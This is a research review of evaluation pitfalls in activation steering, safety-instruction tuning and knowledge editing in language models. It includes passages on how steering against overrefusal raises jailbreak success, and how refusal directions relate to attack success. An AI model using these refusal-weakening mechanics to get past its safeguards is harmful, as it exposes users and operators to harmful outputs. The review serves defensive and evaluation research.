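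Some of the loss may also come from settings that are actually worse because they were chosen on fewer questions. Ye and colleagues don't report the size of the splits or the held-out scores for each source, so readers can't separate these effects. They acknowledge that their main scores may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

Changing the judge had a bigger effect than changing the tuning rule. When the more lenient Gemma-3-27B rescored the answers, the prompt-only score on Llama rose from 33.6% to 79.7%. The gain over answer-only hardly changed on Llama, but it fell by 9 points on Qwen (from 31.3 to 22.1) and by 11 on Gemma (from 30.5 to 19.4). Held-out tuning reduced the gain by 2 or 3 points.

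Ye and colleagues did not check their proposed improvement on held-out questions. For each hybrid prompt, they subtract the activations the model produces when it reads only the final question and unfinished answer. This raised success by 9 to 26 points over vectors built from ordinary pairs of opposite examples, again using the best score from the grid. If choosing the strength on separate questions lowered this method's score by 2 or 3 points as well, most of the improvement would remain.

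### Random vectors as a control

A strength chosen on separate questions can still produce a misleading gain if almost any disturbance of the model would improve the score. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a study of sycophancy. They ask whether vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic or Judge, reduce sycophancy as effectively as a CAA vector built for that purpose. The role vectors come from a library released with *The Assistant Axis*.

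The test has 300 philosophy questions in which a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Each question appears in both answer orders, because Gemma 2 27B chose the first option 93% of the time. The main score is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other, so a lower score means less sycophancy.

Kelkar and colleagues divide the questions into tuning and test halves. On the tuning half, they try eight strengths, four in each direction, and compare each score with the average for ten random vectors at the same strength. They pick the strength whose score is furthest from that average in the expected direction. They repeat this on five splits and use the strength picked most often, unchanged, on three test sets of 150 questions.

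Between 18 and 22 questions in each test set had also appeared in the tuning half of another split, so only 85% to 88% of the test questions were new. The researchers haven't measured the effect of this overlap, but it should be slight because the search covered only eight widely spaced strengths.

The table shows the change in the sycophancy score.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
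| CAA, built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −1.10 |

On Qwen, random vectors had 39% of the average effect of the three roles and 56% of the effect of CAA. Their effects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.91 at the steering strength used for the roles, so a fairly lucky random vector would have done about as well as Judge. On Gemma, random vectors had about a quarter of either effect and varied much less.

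One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen began with a strong preference for agreeing, scoring +3.00 to Gemma's +1.01. Any disturbance that makes a model less certain tends to bring a high score closer to zero. The score can also improve without much change in the model's choices. Judge reduced Qwen's score by nearly as much as CAA did, but it lowered the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, while CAA lowered it by 20.9.

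Kelkar and colleagues don't give results for strengths tuned on the test questions, so the share of the gain that survives can't be calculated from their study. Their averages also depend on which roles are included, and held-out questions can't prevent that kind of selection. The three roles in the main analysis averaged 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. That analysis left out two similar roles, Scientist and Contrarian, which reduced sycophancy on Gemma when added and on Qwen when subtracted. Including them at their chosen strengths would lower the averages to 59% and 92%. They report the dropped results in full and warn that leaving them out changes the averages.

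A tuning rule can also select a bad setting even when the tuning data is separate from the test data. For a role called Pacifist, the rule selected the highest strength on Qwen, at which the model got stuck repeating phrases such as "the truth that is the truth". The rule used only the sycophancy score and did not check whether the text was readable.

### Safety instructions that pass a first screen

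*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) tunes a safety instruction, the text before a conversation that tells a model to refuse dangerous requests. This isn't activation steering, but it raises the same question of whether settings that look good on one set of prompts also work on others. The researchers want to reduce both answers to harmful requests and overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

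Let a be the model's activation vector at the last token of a request without the instruction, and b the vector with it. Dherin and colleagues measure the instruction's influence by:

λ = (a · b) / (a · a)

If the instruction changes nothing, b equals a and λ is 1. They then adjust the instruction to minimise:

−(average λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

The first term strengthens the instruction's influence on harmful requests, and the second weakens it on harmless ones. The weight ρ sets the balance between the two terms, and each search tries 16 values of ρ.

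The researchers use 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, split equally into training, validation and test sets. They save many versions of the instruction during training, keep those that make fewer errors of both kinds than the original on the validation set, and retest them on the test set.

In the table, "soft tokens" means that the search directly changes the instruction's token vectors, which makes the instruction unreadable. DRO, an earlier method, also changes the token vectors but has a different objective. The other searches add a suffix of ordinary tokens. The models are two sizes of Gemma 3.

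| Search | Model and instruction | Better on validation | Still better on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens | 1B, short | 11 | 10 |
| Unrestricted suffix | 1B, short | 11 | 10 |
| Readable suffix | 1B, short | 65 | 31 |
| DRO | 1B, short | 137 | 88 |
| Soft tokens | 4B, short | 606 | 380 |
| Soft tokens | 1B, long | 8 | 1 |
| Unrestricted suffix | 1B, long | 18 | 3 |

The 10-out-of-11 results are the most favourable. For comparison, a version that is truly no better or worse than the original would appear better on both measures about a quarter of the time, if the errors in the two measures are independent. The readable suffixes did better than this but still failed more often than not. (The paper's text says that all 18 suffixes for the long instruction let through more harmful requests on the test set, but its table shows a reduction for three.)

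Even 10 out of 11 is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the 11 versions came from the last stages of a single training run and were probably very similar. A version also counted as better if both average errors fell by any amount, and only one of the ten had a statistically significant reduction in both.

That version reduced successful harmful requests by 3.9 points and overrefusal by 4.0. But the researchers picked it as the strongest after seeing the test results, which brings back the selection effect that the test set was meant to remove. The reductions averaged 2.0 and 1.8 points across all 11 versions that passed the first screen, which is a fairer estimate of what that screen achieved.

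The screen was noisy because it used only one response to each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At an error rate of 15%, the standard error is 3.6 points, larger than most of the improvements. The problem was worse for the long instruction. The original let through only 1.2% of harmful requests on the validation set, so a new version could pass only by letting through at most one. On the test set the original's rate was 4.6%, which suggests that many versions passed by chance or because the validation requests were easier.

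However, selection can't explain all the failures with the long instruction. One soft-token version refused 92% of harmless test requests, but to pass the screen it must have refused fewer than about 46% on the validation set. That difference is too large to be luck on 100 requests. Dherin and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, since this search adjusts about 380 token vectors at once. But they trained on a different set, so overfitting to the validation requests could happen only through the choice of versions and training settings. The overrefusal rate also varied a lot between repeated runs on the same test requests, so unstable measurement may have contributed.

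The researchers also tested the versions of the short instruction on AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, without choosing again. Of 97 versions, 71 let through fewer harmful requests than the original instruction. These included all 11 soft-token versions, which let through a median of 11.9%, compared with 16.0% for the original. AdvBench has no harmless requests, so this test can't show whether the versions also refused too many of those.

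### Keeping the strength and changing the prompt

Ding and colleagues test steering on multiple-choice questions, then change the prompts without retuning the steering strength. They tell the model that it is taking part in an independent AI governance body's assessment of steering vectors, relabel the options from A and B to 1 and 2, or encode the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

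The table shows how much CAA and a probe-based method changed the average probability of the target answer, in percentage points, on hallucination and refusal questions in four models. The paper calls the probe-based method ITI, but this version adds one vector at one layer, whereas the original Inference-Time Intervention changes selected attention heads.

| Change to the prompt | Average change | Range |
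|---|---|---|
| Assessment role | −1 | −15 to +13 |
| Options labelled 1 and 2 | −2 | −15 to +4 |
| Base64 encoding | −20 | −35 to 0 |

The first two changes had little effect on average but a large one in some cases. With CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the assessment role reduced the probability of the target answer on hallucination questions from 78% to 67%. On refusal questions with the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised the probability from 75% to 86%.

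These figures don't show how much of the steering gain survived, because the results table has no unsteered scores for the changed prompts. With the original prompt, the unsteered model scored 59% on the hallucination questions. If the assessment role also lowered that score by 11 points, the whole gain survived. If the score stayed at 59%, 8 of the original 19 points survived.

The missing baseline matters most for Base64. Every steered model scored between 46% and 51%, about what guessing between two options would give. The models probably couldn't read the questions, and if so, the result is little evidence about steering.

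Ding and colleagues nevertheless use the worst result under any changed prompt to decide whether a method is robust. They divide the score with the changed prompt by the original score and require at least 0.80. On refusal questions, only CAA on Gemma-7B passed:

Gemma-7B: 48 / 58 = 0.83. Llama-2-7B-Chat: 51 / 77 = 0.66.

Both models fell to about chance, but Gemma passed because its steered score started lower and so dropped less. A ratio of gains over the unsteered model would avoid this problem.

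The benchmark's test of side effects is more informative. A method passes if it loses an average of at most 2 points on four general benchmarks, including MMLU. At the fixed strengths, CAA passed on all four models and the probe-based method failed on all four.

### Small validation sets and similar questions

With a validation set as small as the 50 questions in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, a researcher may pick a worse strength. Suppose one strength has a true accuracy of 60% and another 55%, with a correlation of 0.8 between their answers. A researcher would pick the worse one about 13% of the time with 50 validation questions, and about 18% with 32. The average loss in accuracy is less than a point, because the two strengths differ by only five points. The loss can be larger with more candidates.

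A more serious limitation is that validation and test questions are usually very similar. Ye and colleagues split a single set of general questions, and Kelkar and colleagues split a single set of philosophy questions. Dherin and colleagues also match their splits for subject and difficulty, using the original short instruction's results on every request, including the test requests. Matching makes the comparison more precise, but it also makes the test requests more like the validation requests than new requests from real users would be.

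Researchers may also be more likely to publish a held-out check when their result survives it. If the check by Ye and colleagues had eliminated the difference between sources, they might have changed the paper's main claim or never published it. The surviving share of about 0.9 is therefore more likely too high than too low for steering papers in general. Dherin and colleagues are a partial exception because their appendices include the searches in which most apparent improvements failed.

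## Steering against overrefusal: gains that hold and a safety loss that standard tests miss

An intervention's gain can hold up on new questions even though the intervention does damage that standard tests miss. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to reduce overrefusal, choosing the settings on separate validation data. The steered models answered more harmless requests in the test set and still refused nearly all plainly harmful ones. But jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeeded more often.

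### Efficacy and specificity

Efficacy is whether an intervention changes the property it targets. Specificity is whether it changes only that property. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts:

- General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities, which they measure with benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths problems.
- Control specificity concerns closely related behaviour that should stay the same. For overrefusal, this is the refusal of harmful requests.
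- Robust specificity concerns the same related behaviour under changed conditions, such as when jailbreak text comes before the harmful request.

Two of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they list tested control specificity at least in part, and none tested robust specificity. Ding and colleagues' side-effect test also covers only general specificity.

### Five methods and one selection rule

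The target is a request that sounds harmful but isn't, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé built each steering vector from 256 training examples, using five methods:

- Difference in means works as in contrastive activation addition (CAA).
- A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier that separates wanted from unwanted examples.
- A supervised steering vector is a vector trained to make the wanted answers more probable.
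- ReFT-r1 combines the probe with this kind of training.
- Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for false refusal, subtracts part of its overlap with the direction for true refusal, and removes what is left from the model's activations.

All five methods also used harmful requests so that the vectors would preserve justified refusals. The first four paired these requests with refusals as examples of the desired behavior.

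The search covered five steering strengths, every layer and the last five token positions, which comes to 800 settings for a 32-layer model. Goyal and Daumé chose the setting that did best on 100 validation examples by this measure:

(compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful) − (compliance with harmful requests)

They then scored it on separate test questions.

### What improved and what got worse

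The table gives each model's unsteered score, followed by the range of changes across the five methods. PHTest and ORBench-hard both measure compliance with harmless requests. The training examples come from PHTest, and ORBench-hard is a separate collection. The last two columns are safety scores based on Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, where higher scores are safer.

| Model | PHTest | ORBench-hard | Harmful requests, plain | Harmful requests, jailbreak |
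|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.43 (−0.21 to +0.57) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.52 (−0.02 to +0.38) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama-3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.64 (+0.02 to +0.31) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma-2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.35 (+0.15 to +0.20) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

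Compliance rose on PHTest in all 20 combinations of model and method, and on ORBench-hard in 18. The exceptions were supervised steering vectors on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. On the two larger models, most gains were bigger on ORBench-hard than on PHTest, where the unsteered models already answered 84% of the requests.

Safety on plain harmful requests changed little. The largest drop was 0.10, with the linear probe on Llama-8B, and three methods dropped by 0.07 or 0.08 on Llama-3B. These safety scores may be slightly too high because some test requests had probably also helped to build the vectors. Goyal and Daumé took the harmful requests for both training and testing from JailbreakBench, which has only 100.

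On jailbreak prompts, safety fell in every combination. The test put 25 jailbreak texts in front of 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts. On Llama-8B, the linear probe lowered the safety score from 0.55 to 0.25. (Goyal and Daumé describe the losses on this model as 35% to 55%, which are percentages of the unsteered score.)

The only loss that wasn't statistically significant was 0.05, for the supervised vector on Qwen-7B. But that vector badly damaged the model, lowering MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33 and GSM8K accuracy from 0.19 to 0.02. The selection rule didn't measure general ability either.

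Methods that reduced overrefusal more also tended to lose more jailbreak resistance. The correlation between the PHTest gain and the jailbreak loss is at least 0.9 on three models and about 0.5 on Llama-3B. These figures are rough because each is based on only five methods, but they suggest that the gain and the loss are connected.

Goyal and Daumé found the same problem in a second task, steering models to follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. Steering raised accuracy on this task by 0.08 to 0.27 and hardly changed answers to questions without any text. But when the text was on a related topic and irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.25. With ReFT-r1 on Qwen-7B, it fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The models had apparently learned to rely on whatever text they received.

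### Why jailbreak prompts behave differently

To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen-7B's layer-20 activations for four kinds of request along the two directions in which the activations vary most. Harmful requests with jailbreak text were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones were. Steering towards compliance could therefore push the requests with jailbreak text into the region where the model answers.

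A simple threshold model shows how this would work. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, suggest thinking of refusal as a score w · h, where h is the activation vector and w is a direction that represents harmfulness. The model refuses when the score is above some threshold. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes every request's score by the same amount:

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

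Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and steering lowers every score by 3. A harmless request that sounds harmful falls from 6 to 3, so the model now answers it. A plain harmful request falls from 10 to 7, so the model still refuses it. A harmful request with jailbreak text falls from 7 to 4, so the model now answers it too. Testing only the first two requests would suggest that steering had worked perfectly.

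The real evidence is less conclusive, because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation space and Goyal and Daumé didn't change the positions of the jailbreak prompts to see whether the safety loss disappeared.

### Why sound tuning didn't prevent the loss

The selection rule balanced usefulness against safety, but it measured safety only on plain harmful requests. The unsteered models already handled these well, and moderate steering changed that very little, so the safety term probably didn't help much in separating good settings from bad ones. More validation examples of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because none would have contained jailbreak text.

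If the rule had added up the changes in PHTest compliance, safety on plain harmful requests and safety on jailbreak prompts, with equal weight, the chosen settings would have been worse than no steering for all five methods on Llama-8B and three of the five on Qwen-7B, based on the published test scores. They would still have been better than no steering for every method on the two smaller models. Whether steering was worthwhile therefore depends on the model and on how much weight an operator gives to jailbreaks.

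In a more extreme case, Xiong and colleagues steered models towards compliance using only harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 0%, while the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. Their rule for choosing the steering strength may have made this worse. According to an appendix, they looked for a strength that gave good answers to harmless prompts and a low refusal rate, but they measured the refusal rate on harmful questions. If so, the rule rewarded strengths that made the model answer harmful questions.

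### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Jailbreak resistance isn't the only thing a selection rule can miss. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used five methods to steer three models on refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured what else changed. Their benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. They summarise the side effects as:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

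The average covers every dataset outside the steered area. Because the differences are squared, an unintended improvement counts as much as an unintended decline of the same size.

Siu and colleagues normally discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts too much, then chose the layer and strength with the best validation score for the target behaviour. Without this filter, steering on refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement (changes in behaviours that weren't targeted) often more than doubled. Their refusal steering aimed to remove refusals of harmful requests, to test the model's vulnerability, so the results don't show how an intervention against overrefusal would perform.

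They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target behaviour. It usually reduced the side effects without making steering less effective. It did poorly on bias because the prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so the condition triggered too often.

Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning. For social behaviours such as sycophancy, it was about 5% on two models and over 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this difference could be noise, since the social tests have only about 110 prompts each. If steering changed one answer in ten at random, a score would typically move by 3 points on 110 prompts and by 1.4 points on 500. Noise of that size can't explain the Llama result. General benchmarks, the most common check for side effects, therefore seem to test the abilities that steering disturbs least.

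### Vectors for unrelated behaviours

Steering can weaken refusals even when it targets an unrelated behaviour. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and self-awareness on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model answered) by less than 15 percentage points. When simple jailbreak text was added to the requests, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour.

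To explain the differences, the researchers compared each vector with a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Jailbreaks generally succeeded more often with vectors that pointed away from this direction and less often with those that pointed towards it. For one kind of jailbreak, a vector's alignment with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in success between vectors on every model except the smallest, where it explained almost none.

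A self-awareness vector's alignment with the refusal direction also predicted overrefusal. On Qwen models, a vector that pointed away from the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed towards it increased them sharply. This supports the idea that less overrefusal and weaker jailbreak resistance can have the same cause.

If the overlap were the whole cause, removing it should restore safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector v that lies along the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1:

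v' = v − (v · r)r

Removing the component along the refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% on the five larger models. So although the refusal direction predicts the damage well, it accounts for only a small part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

### Tuning on jailbreak prompts as well

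One possible remedy is to include jailbreak prompts when building the vector or choosing its strength, but Goyal and Daumé doubt this would be enough, because a vector tuned on known attacks may fail against new ones.

Later evidence is more encouraging. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, also remove one direction from a steering vector, but they learn that direction instead of using the standard refusal direction. They choose the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, including three types of jailbreak, while limiting changes to the steering effect and to refusals of harmless requests.

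On Qwen2.5-14B, the original vectors raised average attack success from 9.0% to 26.8%, and the corrected ones lowered it to 7.5%. Removing the standard refusal direction instead lowered it only to 18.8%. The correction also worked on three types of jailbreak that the search did not include. Across three models and six steering strengths, the original vectors raised average success on these jailbreaks by up to 47.7 points, and the corrected vectors raised it by at most 4.4. The corrected vectors kept, on average, at least 88% of the intended steering effect on each model.

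However, Li and Kasneci steered corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, where the loss of refusals is a side effect that a correction can reverse without undoing the intended change. Steering against overrefusal is meant to reduce refusals, so the same correction could undo part of the intended change.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the correction could also remove useful reductions in overrefusal. With positive steering, the three original vectors happened to reduce refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests by 5.6, 2.4 and 4.4 points. After the correction, refusals were 1.8 points below the unsteered model's rate for the first vector and within 0.2 points of it for the other two. (Another table gives a reduction of 1.8 points for the first vector even before the correction, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) The search penalised increases in refusal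 but did not reward reductions. A version that counted lower overrefusal as part of the intended effect might keep more of them.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They built the vector from both harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered model's 4%. Under an attack that keeps rewriting the request, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. But the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests, so there was almost no overrefusal to reduce.

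Goyal and Daumé had already included harmful requests paired with refusals in their training examples, but this made little difference. Jailbreak safety on Llama-8B fell by 0.19 to 0.30 with these pairs and by 0.27 to 0.32 without them. The smallest loss, 0.19, came from the supervised vector, which also made the model refuse more of the harmless requests in ORBench-hard.

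## Knowledge editing: near-perfect scores that fall under ordinary question answering

Papers on knowledge editing commonly report that more than 95% of edits succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. The methods averaged 97% success under the usual scoring, but 38.5% on the same questions when the edited model had to write its own answers. Nearly all of this difference comes from how the usual test works, and very little could come from tuning on the test questions.

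### How editing papers score an edit

Researchers check three properties after an edit. The near-perfect scores are for reliability, or efficacy, which is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. The other two are generalisation, which is whether the model still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded, and locality, which is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

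The usual reliability test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit. It also feeds the correct answer to the model while the model is answering, a practice known as teacher forcing, and it ignores anything the model would write beyond the length of that answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives formal definitions, which amount to this. For each position j in the answer, the model picks the most probable token given:

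Under teacher forcing, a model predicts token j of its answer from the question and the correct tokens 1 to j − 1. In ordinary generation, the earlier tokens are the ones the model produced itself.

The score is the share of tokens that match the correct answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that teacher forcing takes little compute because the model can process the question and the whole answer in a single pass. Ordinary generation needs a new step for every token.

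Suppose a researcher edits a model to answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. In this invented example, each name is one token:

| Text the model has received | Model's next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Wilhelm | Wilhelm |
| The question and "Wilhelm" | Wien | Conrad |
| The question and "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen |

The edit scores two out of three, or 67%. Without teacher forcing, the model would have written "Wilhelm Wien", who is a different physicist.

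An edited model can also get full marks for a wrong answer. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the question was "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" and the correct answer was "April 1st". The edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test stops after "April 1st" and counts the edit as a complete success.

Teacher forcing can't explain a failure like this one. A model that picks every token correctly when given the correct earlier tokens will also write the correct answer unaided, as long as the prompt is the same and it always picks the most probable token. So when an edit has a perfect score, any failure in ordinary use must come from a change in the prompt or from what the model writes after the answer.

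*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for judging whether an edit succeeded. Under the common, lenient rule, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Under the stricter rule, it has to be the most probable next token. GPT-2 XL edited with the PMET method scored 57% under the lenient rule and 22% under the strict one. Before editing, the model already scored 22% under the lenient rule and 0% under the strict one.

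### The QAEdit retest

Yang and colleagues built the QAEdit dataset from 19,249 questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each of three models, they kept the 10,000 to 13,000 questions that the unedited model got wrong. They made each edit to a fresh copy of the original model. In the stricter test, they put a short instruction before the question and let the model write until it produced a stop token, such as a full stop or a new line. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the answer was correct.

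Of the six methods, FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and MEND uses a second network to predict the weight change. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory. The table gives each method's percentage reliability on QAEdit, averaged across the models.

| Method | Usual scoring | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 58 |
| MEND (two models) | 92 | 44 |
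| ROME | 93 | 61 |
| MEMIT | 92 | 59 |
| GRACE | 99 | 2 |
| WISE | 96 | 12 |

Scores also fall sharply on ZsRE and CounterFact, two older editing benchmarks, so harder questions don't explain the fall on QAEdit. Under the usual scoring, the average was 96% on both QAEdit and ZsRE. When the models wrote out their answers, the average was 44% on ZsRE and 56% on CounterFact.

Giving the share of the reported gain that survives would be misleading here, because the scoring changed and the unedited models' scores under the usual rule are missing. Those scores may be well above zero. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reports that an unedited GPT-J scored 28% on ZsRE by token matching but 7% when it had to write the answers.

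### Which part of the test mattered most

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied parts of the test on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and every method except MEND. The table below orders their published scores so that each row adds one change to the test.

| Test | ROME | Average of five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.0 | 80.5 |
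| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 61.3 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 34.4 |

In this order, letting the model decide when to stop lowers scores by 20 points on average, and removing teacher forcing lowers them by 19. Most of the 17-point drop from adding an instruction comes from GRACE, which fell from 99.8% to 41.2%.

The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, but letting the model end its own output causes the largest drop in either order. Without the added instruction, that change lowers the score by 61 points, while removing teacher forcing lowers it by only 4 and switching to a judge by 2.5. With the original edit prompt, the model gets nearly every token right, so teacher forcing hides few errors. The instruction makes errors more common, but it also helps the model stop in time.

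The drop in score when the model has to end its own answer may overstate how often the edited fact is missing. The judge is told to reject answers that repeat themselves, so a model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times in a row fails just as it would with the wrong name. Yang and colleagues found repetition, irrelevant additions and false statements, but don't report how common each was. The fourth row is the better guide to whether the model begins with the right answer, with 78% for ROME and 54% on average.

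### A thousand edits in a row

In practice, an operator would make many edits to the same model. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive QAEdit edits, written answers were correct only 9.3% of the time on average. They say this average excludes FT-M, but the scores in their table give 9.3% only if FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%.

Stricter scoring explains only part of the drop, because the average under the usual scoring also fell, to about 42%. The edits also damaged unrelated knowledge. Models edited with FT-M kept between 0.4% and 20% of their answers to unrelated questions. Models edited with GRACE kept all of them, but got only about 2% of the edited facts right.

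Some of the failure comes from poor implementation. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers point out that the model in editing papers is usually trained on each new fact until it has learned it, and only then on the next, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set repeatedly. Switching FT-M to repeated passes raised reliability after 1,000 ZsRE edits from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. However, the operator has to keep the earlier edits and train on them again.

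### Negated questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an edited model has learned a fact or only a link between two names. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

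They tested nine locate-then-edit methods and made 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the edit's target answer, as a range across methods. In the last column, the edit was negated ("is not English") but the test prompt was not.

| Dataset | Normal edit, normal prompt | Normal edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, normal prompt |
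|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Wiki-CounterFact is an exception for negated prompts, where the models rarely gave the target answer. Even there, a third to a half of the negated edits caused the model to learn the claim they negated.

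The tables have no results for an unedited model on negated prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Darrieux was French, so an unedited model could truthfully complete "is not" with "English", but it seems unlikely to produce the edit's particular target 70% or 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the edited models would label the new fact true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3 labelled it true in 46% to 77% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in only 27% to 37%. These figures are probably a little too low because of how the researchers handled cases where the model had already answered "true" before the edit. They dropped such a case if the answer stayed the same after the edit, but counted it as a failure if the answer changed.

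### Prompts that bring back the old answer

An edited model may also return to its old answer, which Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. To test for it, they put text about the old answer before the edit prompt, such as a Wikipedia summary, the old answer repeated several times, or a question like "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

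On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect a model's other knowledge, scored 100% on the usual efficacy measure. But the edited model gave the old answer 73% of the time when a Wikipedia summary of that answer came before the prompt, 68% with repetition, and 35% with a question. PMET had similar results. Xie and colleagues trace the problem partly to attention heads in later layers, which still carry the old answer. These editing methods change the feed-forward blocks but not those heads.

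However, these percentages overstate how often ordinary edits fail, because Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND return to the old answer.

### Rankings that change with the metric and batch size

Pohl and colleagues compared MEMIT with three other ways to update a model. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, in-context editing puts the new facts in the prompt, and a retriever adds only those that seem relevant to the question. The table shows accuracy on CounterFact for GPT-J after 16 simultaneous edits.

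| Scoring | Unedited | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than old | 61 | 87 | 69 | 79 | 80 |
| Token matching | 10 | 31 | 36 | 39 | 37 |
| New answer appears in written text | 20 | 46 | 44 | 51 | 51 |

MEMIT comes first under the rule that CounterFact normally uses and last under token matching. (The paper's text says that it is also last on written text, but LoRA is slightly lower.)

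Results also depend on how many edits are made at once. With small batches, the two methods that add facts to the prompt beat MEMIT on two harder datasets. In-context editing's scores fell sharply on ZsRE and CounterFact above 64 edits, because the new facts no longer fitted in the prompt, while MEMIT's fell less as batches grew. Pohl and colleagues had tuned LoRA for batches of 16, and it often did much worse with larger ones.

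Written answers can also produce false successes. GPT-J wrote that the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked in the Italian Parliament, then mentioned that he was born in Rome. The expected answer was Rome, so a simple text search marked the reply correct. Such errors became more common once the text exceeded about 30 tokens.

### Tuning on the test edits

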